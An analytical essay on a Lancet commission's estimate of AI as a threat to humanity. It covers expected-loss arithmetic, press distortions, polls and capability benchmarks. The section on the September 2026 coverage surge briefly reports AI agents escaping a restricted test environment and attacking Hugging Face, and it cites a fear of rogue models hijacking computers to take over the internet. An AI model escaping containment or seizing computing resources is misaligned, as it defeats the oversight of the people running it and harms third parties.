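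The specialists' row comes close to the commission's 10.4 billion, so the commission may have used the specialists' 3%. But the nuclear estimate suggests that it might equally have blended the two panels' figures. If 133 million deaths correspond to 9.35 billion DALYs, about 70 healthy years are lost per death. That is a lot, perhaps because famine kills many young children or because the total includes illness among survivors. If every death from AI also meant 70 lost years, the extinction of ten billion people would amount to 700 billion DALYs, and 10.4 billion would imply a probability of about 1.5%, which is not far from the average of the two panels' figures.

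By this second method, the specialists' 3% would give 21 billion, nearly the level of obesity, and the superforecasters' 0.4% would give 2.8 billion. The choice of panel still changes the result by a factor of seven or eight, enough to separate a leading threat from one that barely meets the threshold, even if everyone agrees on how to treat a disaster that leaves survivors.

Those lesser disasters add less to the expected loss than extinction does, even though both the specialists and the superforecasters consider them much more likely. The 12% that the specialists gave for a catastrophe in the tournament includes their 3% for extinction, which leaves about 9% for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. If such a disaster killed a billion people, the loss would be 37.5 billion years by the first method, and a 9% chance of it would add about 3.4 billion to the specialists'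 total. By the same reasoning, the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe would add about 0.7 billion to theirs.

### When the disaster comes

The expected loss depends on a disaster's date as well as its probability, because an earlier extinction eliminates more of the years before 2100. If the specialists' 3% stays the same but all the danger falls before 2050, the expected loss rises from 11 billion to about 19 billion, and AI moves up to second place. If all the danger falls after 2075, the loss is under 4 billion. A forecast that AGI will come sooner would therefore raise AI's rank even if nobody thought AGI had become more likely to kill people.

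That is partly because the count stops in 2100. An extinction in 2099 counts as the loss of only one year in this calculation, although everyone alive would lose the rest of their lives and nobody would be born after them. Ordinary DALY calculations avoid part of the problem by counting all the years a person could have expected to live, even those after the period ends, but they still leave out people who would have been born later.

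### Future generations

Even the simple calculation counts some people who would never be born. If humanity died out in 2030, they would include most of the ten billion people who would otherwise have been alive in 2100. Philosophers who study population ethics have long disagreed about whether a person who never exists has lost anything, and DALY calculations usually count only losses to people who exist.

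Dockrill explains that in the commission's estimate, more schooling reduces the expected burden of disease partly because it slows population growth, so fewer people are born and fewer fall ill. Anyone who counts people never born as a loss from extinction has to explain why they are not also a loss when parents choose smaller families. One answer is that a smaller population can still live well and continue, which extinction rules out. That is a reason to treat extinction as a special kind of harm, but it doesn't come from adding up healthy years, and under a strict count of illness extinction would be a benefit because it would prevent all later disease.

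If future people do count and the calculation runs to 3100 instead of 2100, whether AI overtakes obesity depends on what happens to obesity. The commission's 23.1 billion is about 0.31 billion years of health per year. A 3% chance that ten billion people are missing is an expected loss of 0.3 billion years per year, which is almost the same. If people kept losing health to obesity at today's rate forever, a longer horizon would never put AI first on the specialists' figures.

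Obesity is unlikely to be so permanent. If medicine solved it in 2150, its total would stop at about 38 billion. The expected loss from AI by 3100 would reach about 310 billion with the specialists' probability and 41 billion with the superforecasters', so AI would rank above obesity whichever panel the commission used. People who give great weight to future generations, as 80,000 Hours does, can therefore put AI at the top without settling which panel is right, but they must believe that the harm from AI would be permanent and that most other harms would not.

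### Discounting

Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a rate of 3% a year, common in health economics, a healthy year in 2100 counts for about a ninth of a healthy year today. If obesity does its damage at a steady rate, its 23.1 billion lost healthy years shrink to about 9.3 billion. The specialists' 11 billion for AI shrinks by a larger proportion, to about 3 billion, because more of the expected loss comes late in the century. The superforecasters' figure falls to 0.4 billion, below the bar.

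Discounting also makes the distant future almost irrelevant. With the specialists' probability, including every year after 2100 would raise AI's discounted loss by only about 1.1 billion. The generations that dominated the calculation to 3100 would together count for less than the people alive in the next few decades.

The usual reasons for discounting money don't transfer well to health. People can invest money and expect to be richer later, but a healthy year in 2100 will presumably be worth as much to the person living it as one is now. A better reason to discount future health is that something else might destroy humanity first, so those years would never have existed anyway. But this supports only a very low rate. Even the 6% total risk of extinction by 2100 that experts estimated in the 2022 tournament works out to less than 0.1% a year. At that rate, a healthy year in 2100 would still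 count for more than 90% as much as one today.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

Critics of expected loss complain that it can rank any risk first if the harm is large enough. For example, someone might claim that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. Counting only the years up to 2100, the expected loss is 375 years of life, or about five full lives. But Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If the population stayed at ten billion throughout that time, the expected loss would be ten billion years of life, about the same as the commission's figure for AI. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the experiment's rank depends on a made-up number.

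Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises to return with a reward so vast that even a tiny chance he is honest makes the trade look worthwhile. Most people conclude that the arithmetic has gone wrong, but they disagree about how.

The commission's figure for AI isn't a clear case of this. It counts losses over one century, and a 0.4% chance is one in 250, a far higher risk than an airline would accept for a flight. On the simple calculation, AI passes the one-billion threshold if the chance of extinction is above about one in 375, which is small but not absurd. The objection applies much more strongly to advocates who count a billion years of future people, since almost any probability would then put a risk at the top of the list.

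The complaint that the probabilities are ill-founded is harder to answer. CNN quotes the commission's admission that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened, and reports that the commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters. The estimate for obesity draws on records of illness and death from 204 countries and territories. The estimate for AI uses the same unit and number of digits, which makes it look as well founded as the one for obesity.

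Defenders reply that leaving AI out would also be a guess, because it would in practice treat AI's expected loss as zero, a bolder estimate than any group in the table gave. This is a good argument for putting some number on the danger, but not for choosing 3% over 0.4%. It also applies to mirror life, whose expected loss the commission in effect set to zero.

One compromise is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. That would exclude the physics experiment and keep AI, but the result would depend on how finely someone divides the dangers. If the superforecasters' 0.4% were spread evenly over five pathways, each would be 0.08%, and all five would drop off the list even though the total risk hadn't changed.

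One way to correct a ranking is to trust uncertain estimates less. Suppose ten threats are equally bad, but researchers can measure five of them accurately and might be wrong about the other five by a factor of three in either direction. The top-ranked threat will almost certainly be one of the uncertain five, because its estimate happened to be too high. A high rank for AI is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same rank for smoking, whose harm is easier to measure. But the bottom-ranked threat will probably be one of the uncertain five as well, so uncertainty is no reason to assume that AI is less dangerous than its estimate.

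The commission separated the two kinds of threat in a "threat pyramid", with AI and nuclear conflict at the top because they could end humanity and the other 15 threats in the tier below. This makes sense, since AI and nuclear conflict both involve rare disasters and their estimates depend on judgement. There is a little more historical evidence about the risk of nuclear war, as the commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. But AI leads nuclear conflict by only about one billion DALYs, and the ranges of their estimates are 15.6 and 24.5 billion wide, so the figures don't justify calling either one the greater threat.

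## How the press reports AI as a top risk

The Lancet commission launched its report on 11 October 2026 and declined to rank its 17 threats. Two days later, 24/7 Wall St. ran a headline that put AI at the top of the list, but in the article McIntyre writes that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics come top. Neither version matches the commission's figures, which put obesity first, AI fourth and climate change far below both.

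### From the Lancet report to the headlines

Read charitably, "leads" in McIntyre's headline might refer to the worst case, since AI shares the top of the commission's "threat pyramid" with nuclear war. Other outlets may also have encouraged the idea that AI leads the list by the order in which they presented the threats. Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* and UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* both mention AI and nuclear war first, then give the other threats in roughly alphabetical order, ending with unhealthy ageing. Anyone who took that order for a ranking would conclude that AI is the gravest threat and unhealthy ageing the least grave.

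The summary line of McIntyre's article refers to "17 threats that could end humanity by 2100", and the news site Archyde also wrote of 17 threats of extinction. The commission described only two of the 17, AI and nuclear conflict, as threats of extinction. The rest include smoking, alcohol and childhood malnutrition, which shorten an enormous number of lives but could hardly wipe out the species. McIntyre's article contradicts its own summary line, because it quotes the commission's sentence about extinction, which names only AI and nuclear conflict.

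McIntyre also changes who does the harm. The commission lists "malicious use", with examples that include people designing biological weapons with AI. In McIntyre's account, AI itself creates and spreads the plague, achieving "its goal of erasing humanity". He didn't invent the hostile machine, since loss of control of an AGI is another of the commission's pathways, but he gives it a role that the commission gave to people. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, describes a warning by the researchers Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people who drive the harm. McIntyre's paragraph is a good example of this confusion.

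CNN kept most of the caveats. Its headline refers to 17 global threats to health and humanity without putting any of them first. The article attributes a risk of extinction to only two of the threats, and it reports the forecasters' disagreement about AI and the lack of hard data behind the estimate. Its comparison with obesity is mistaken, but it otherwise gives readers a fair idea of what the commission did.

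Other outlets put the caveats below the headline, where people who read only headlines miss them. Business Today warns in its headline that the threats "could devastate humanity", then explains that the commission isn't predicting an AI disaster or a nuclear war. UA.NEWS leads with extinction but reports that the probability is low. It also quotes commission member Ibrahim Abubakar, who said the aim was to show policymakers how much their decisions could change, not to frighten anyone.

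### Other changes between study and headline

Press reports can also rename the danger. A Breitbart headline rendered the Delphi panel's item "dangerous capabilities" as "AI Attacking Humans", which leaves out the misuse and malfunctions that the item also covers. The phrase would better fit the panel's separate item for misaligned AI. The panel rated that item as less likely to be catastrophic, so Breitbart gave a leading place to a danger the experts had ranked lower.

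Journalists can mistake AGI for AI in general, or the reverse. Business Today describes the Lancet commission's item as misuse of AI for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and leaves out AGI, which the commission names. A report that AGI came fifth in the World Economic Forum's survey would make the opposite mistake, since the item there was AI in general.

Press reports can also easily lose the conditions attached to a warning. The Lancet editorial that Common Dreams quotes says the harm would be apocalyptic if either danger came about, and that both are unlikely. Without the "if", this becomes a prediction of apocalypse. Headline writers usually compromise with "could", which is accurate but conveys almost nothing about likelihood, since it fits a one-in-two chance as well as a one-in-a-million chance. A headline such as "experts put the chance at 3%, forecasters at 0.4%"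 would be only slightly longer and far more informative.

Most of these changes make a story more frightening, but some coverage is too dismissive. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, objects to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later The Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical". Alarmist and dismissive articles can both make the mistake of giving no estimate of how likely the danger is.

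### Studies of the coverage

A few bad headlines cannot show how common such errors are. Researchers have measured how much the press writes about the risks of AI and which outlets cover them, but these counts don't show whether the coverage is accurate.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the full archive of The Wall Street Journal to build a sample of AI-risk articles from January 2016 to December 2025. The sample begins in 2016 partly because such articles made up a small share of the newspaper's output before then. The author concludes that AI risk has been a prominent and persistent subject since 2016, which means the rise in coverage began well before ChatGPT was released.

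"AI risk" means many things in a financial newspaper, so this shouldn't be read as a decade of growing fear about extinction. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, describes how investors' worries about AI changed within about two years, and none of those worries would belong on a list of threats to humanity. Investors first feared that AI wouldn't work well enough to repay the money spent on it. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked so well it would ruin software companies, and by September they were mainly worried about overpriced shares.

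*Method, Mind, and Morality* reports that the researchers Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare. The paper also cites a study of the volume and tone of AI news that identified four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that faster technological progress is good for humanity.

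The choice of outlets affects what such studies can find. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks across countries and political leanings. Its sample includes 7,983 articles from the United States, 2,114 from Britain and 1,255 from India. Almost two-thirds of the sample comes from American outlets, based on a total of about 12,400 implied by the paper's percentages. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied the most American articles. Together with CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business and Quartz, they account for 39% of the American articles, and business publications have a clear reason to write about lawsuits and lost jobs. The Guardian alone published 38% of the British articles, so a finding about British coverage could largely reflect one left-leaning newspaper. The Times of India published 47% of the Indian articles.

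*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) proposes that risk assessors make more use of the news. It argues that journalists expose many of the harms AI does, and that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of such harms, rely on newspaper articles. This is sensible for harms that have already happened, but it would work badly for ranking AGI against other dangers, because an extinction leaves no incidents to report beforehand. Also, if journalists cover a risk because experts rank it high, and assessors then count the coverage as a sign of its importance, the risk could rise in the ranking without anyone learning anything new about it.

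### The surge of September 2026

Coverage jumped in September 2026, mainly because of what people inside the AI companies said. An incident that summer also contributed, when AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a restricted environment during tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, mentions the attack among the reasons for the alarm.

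Early in the month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Other current and former Anthropic employees also said they believed the risk of extinction was real. According to the Clark Center Forum, their remarks spread on social media and then in the wider press, and many more people learned the term "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will lead to an extinction-level event.

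On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) says the employees' warnings prompted the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down. Their agreement was news in itself because the heads of competing companies rarely call for slower progress in their own field.

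Politicians kept AI risk in the news. On 15 September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called "The Pro-Human Assembly". Sanders had already proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which Trump rejected, saying America should lead the AI race. The dispute, with Sanders and Bannon opposing the president, gave political reporters a reason to cover a subject they might otherwise have left to technology correspondents.

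Also in September, Anthropic stated in the documents for its public share offering that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". CNN repeated this in its story about the Lancet commission. A reader could easily take the company's warning and the commission's finding as two independent assessments that agree, though CNN does not claim this.

The warnings covered different dangers. Kommersant reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a "swarm" of rogue models could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would count as a catastrophe on the Delphi panel's financial scale, but it falls far short of extinction. When warnings of both appear in the same week under headlines about AI doom, readers may think Amodei's short timeline applies to extinction.

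### The commercial motive

Many of the people who warn about AI run companies that sell it, and warning that a product might overpower humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Weldon notes that cynics can see why AI companies would want to talk up their technology shortly before selling shares. An earlier writer in The Wire Science raised a similar suspicion, asking why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". The writer's first answer was that companies sacrifice much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical danger than by dealing with the harm their products already do.

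Financial interest is a good reason to be wary of an executive's estimate, but it doesn't explain why others agree. According to an NDTV report, Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, giving up shares he would have received by staying. Someone who wanted to profit from exaggerating the company's technology would have waited. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included a climate scientist and a former United Nations disarmament official, who had no evident stake in selling chatbots. Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but they can still be wrong.

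Calls to slow down are harder to interpret, because a sincere effort to avoid disaster could at first look much like a cartel to outsiders. A company that slowed down alone would lose business, so that would be strong evidence that it meant what it said. It would sacrifice much less by asking everyone to slow down, and the leading companies could even benefit if this froze their lead. Kommersant points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to develop AI more slowly might look like collusion between competitors and break American antitrust law.

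Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. If that was the real reason, the company gave up an early chance to raise a lot of money. But a company that can raise money privately gives up less by waiting, and poor market conditions would be another reason to wait.

Anthropic's warning to investors is weak evidence for either side. Companies list dangers in share documents partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning may reflect legal caution more than anyone's estimate of the risk. It is also an odd way to advertise shares, since a global catastrophe would presumably wipe out the investment too.

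The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll in which about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings about AI, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% said they had little or no trust in these leaders. The two results are compatible, because people can believe that an executive sincerely fears his product may kill everyone and distrust him for continuing to build it.

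The commercial motive matters most when a ranking relies on someone's word. If an executive gives an estimate of 10% without explaining it, his interests are a reason to give it less weight. An argument such as Carlsmith's doesn't depend on who repeats it, so a critic still has to find the false premise.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

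Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how significant the impact would be if they happened and, in the second and third experiments, how likely they were within ten years.

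The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction complaint were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed, first in the experiment that introduced each question and then in the third experiment, which repeated it.

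| Rating of immediate harms | Change when first tested | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the complaint. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18, which suggests that a frightening story about AI may make people slightly more worried about all of AI's effects.

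Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than their title's claim that extinction stories "do not distract". They also measured only people's opinions straight after reading five headlines. A participant can rate both dangers at 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. Extinction stories could crowd out others there without the study detecting it. All three experiments took place in 2024, when readers had seen much less of this coverage than they had by late September 2026.

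The study is more convincing about what people already worry about. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, uses this finding as its headline. But participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and benefits. Taken literally, this means the end of humanity would have about as much impact as biased software, so these ratings are no better a guide to the worst outcomes than the World Economic Forum's severity scores.

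### American polls after the surge

POLITICO's poll appeared on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, at the height of the coverage. Of these, 17% called the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The Express Tribune rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds".

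The figure then changed in much the same way as the Lancet list. POLITICO's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Common Dreams headline changed "say" to "fear", and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further. The poll asked people how large they thought the risk was, and someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. The majority also depends on counting the people who chose the vague answer "moderate", since only 37% said "significant" or "almost certain".

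A poll of the public can show how worried people are, provided the wording of the questions doesn't influence the answers too much. It isn't evidence of how large the risk is, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* pointed out in commenting on this poll.

Support for stopping AI development depends on the wording of the question. POLITICO asked people to choose between continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits, and pausing, because AI was already "good enough" and a pause would reduce the risks. They preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac's poll, published on 30 September, offered four options. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.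 When a poll doesn't offer slowing down as an option, many people who would have chosen it probably choose a pause instead.

The surge may have changed public opinion less than the headlines suggest. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the "too fast" share at 63% in February. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure and the AP-NORC figures account for nearly everyone, but there is no sign of a large increase. Quinnipiac also found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had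 barely changed since March.

Most Americans want the government to act, whichever party they support. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity.

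Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The Delphi panel and the researchers in the Cybernews survey also ranked misuse first. A headline that reported only the 73% would leave readers thinking mainly of AI acting on its own.

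Voters who worry that AI will cause human extinction don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and at most 2% did both. "Don't care" is too harsh, since people can care a great deal about the issue they rank third, but it is strange to expect AI to end humanity and still rank it below two other issues.

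YouGov (2026) found that only 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, a smaller share than the voters in another poll, taken at almost the same time, who thought extinction likely. Many of those voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or they may have chosen an alarming answer without much thought.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. In their view, concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They were writing ten months before the surge, but Jain's figures fit their explanation.

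Very few polls compare AI with other dangers. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI came fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov had worried that an earlier version of its AI question assumed the technology could end humanity, so it reworded the question and got almost the same result, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 suggests that concern has grown since, although Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is easier to be concerned about than the end of the human race. The increase doesn't show whether AI has moved up from fifth place, because people may have become more worried about nuclear war and pandemics as well.

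## Whether the rankings follow the evidence on timelines and capabilities

Polls show how many people worry about AI, but that worry can come from headlines as easily as from facts. A ranking is more useful if it responds to evidence. If it does, AI's place should change when the systems or the forecasts change a lot, and people who expect AGI soon should usually expect more danger in the next decade. The people whose estimates determine the ranking should also have a reasonable record of prediction.

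### How fast AI has improved

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It pays specialists to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates how each system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which a system succeeds half the time is its "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work alone. A system usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours several times faster.

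The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A point on the index has no meaning outside it, but the index allows comparisons between systems that nobody tested side by side.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (50% success) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
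| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | 167 |

The first two horizons come from METR (2026). The third comes from a newer set of tasks that METR introduced in November, so the comparison is rough. According to The Information's account of that update, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 11 times GPT-5's.

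The Epoch index shows steadier progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Epoch estimates the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and neither figure suggests a slowdown.

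The fastest rise was on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% six months later. But scores on a new test often jump once developers start paying attention to it, and Astra scored much higher under looser rules, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

### What the measures leave out

The length of any one model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which horizons are growing. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In May METR warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable values above 16 hours, so it needed a new set.

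*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and reached a similar conclusion. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, even if only a few people tried it or nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

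METR's older tasks also resemble jobs for a freelancer new to the project, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most work isn't like that. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

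Developers have improved their systems in mathematics and programming largely by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers. This method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. How far skills carry over from one kind of work to the other matters greatly for AGI, but it can't be determined from METR's main chart.

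OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

On these figures, the agents' 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI is probably no more than about three hours, less than a tenth of the working week on METR's chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, because a task that takes a newcomer a week may take an experienced employee much less. OpenAI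 also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks are now harder, the success rates understate the progress. But neither explanation obviously accounts for a tenfold gap, so Naam is right that nobody should read the chart as a measure of how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

### AI's rank beside the measurements

GPT-4 was the leading model when the World Economic Forum ran the survey for its 2024 report. By the survey for the 2026 report, GPT-5 was out and the time horizon had grown about sixtyfold. Yet between the two reports AI rose only from sixth to fifth on the ten-year list, and fell from 29th to 30th on the two-year list.

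This doesn't prove that respondents ignored the evidence. Someone who already expected rapid progress in 2023 had no reason to change their ten-year score when it came. AI also had little room to rise from sixth place, and could do so only by overtaking dangers such as extreme weather, which had not become less serious.

These explanations are weaker for the two-year list, where AI could have risen 28 places. When the World Economic Forum asked about the general outlook over two years, 32% of respondents expected calm or stability for technology, which the organisers describe as relatively positive. If respondents had concluded from the advance in capabilities that serious harm was close, AI should have ranked higher and fewer of them should have expected calm or stability.

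Specialists weren't especially alarmed in the late summer of 2025 either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that he had seen fairly good arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours on the scale METR used at the time. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that several forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, before two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The World Economic Forum's respondents answered while even some of the most worried forecasters were becoming calmer. A flat two-year rank was a fairly reasonable response to that summer's news, even if it looks complacent now.

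Rankings also go out of date before the press reports them. The table shows when people answered and the Epoch score of the leading model at the time.

| Ranking or estimate | When people answered | When it appeared or was used | Leading model when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, used by the Lancet commission | June–October 2022 | October 2026 | Before ChatGPT |
| AI Impacts' fourth survey | December 2024 | September 2026 | o1 (142) |
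| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | August–September 2025 | January 2026 | GPT-5 (150) |
| Delphi study, first round | September 2025 | June 2026 | GPT-5 (150) |
| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (167) |

The leading score rose by about 25 points after researchers answered AI Impacts' fourth survey and before it was published. It had risen by only about 16 points from GPT-4 to o1, the leading model when they answered. The survey's 10% median predates the 25-point rise, so it may not reflect the researchers' views in September 2026.

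Asking the same people twice is a better, more direct way to see whether opinion follows evidence than comparing different groups of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, comparing answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

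Informed people shifted their answers slightly in the direction the evidence pointed. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer. The scale measures importance rather than danger, so the change can't show whether anyone would now rank AI higher as a risk.

### Current timelines

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it very differently. The institute gave the expert panel a demanding definition: a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

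The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The 2050 median is conditional on AGI coming this century. With an 80% chance of that and even odds that it then comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional estimate reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the medians may come from different people, but a headline that experts expect AGI in 2050 overstates their confidence.

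Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, uses less demanding definitions. In late July 2026, its forecasters' median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game, was August 2028. That date had moved later, despite progress on other measures. Their date for a system that meets a stricter standard, which includes assembling a model car, was October 2032. Both Metaculus and the expert panel could therefore be right, even though an AI could count as "general" on Metaculus about twenty years before the panel expects it to outperform top professionals.

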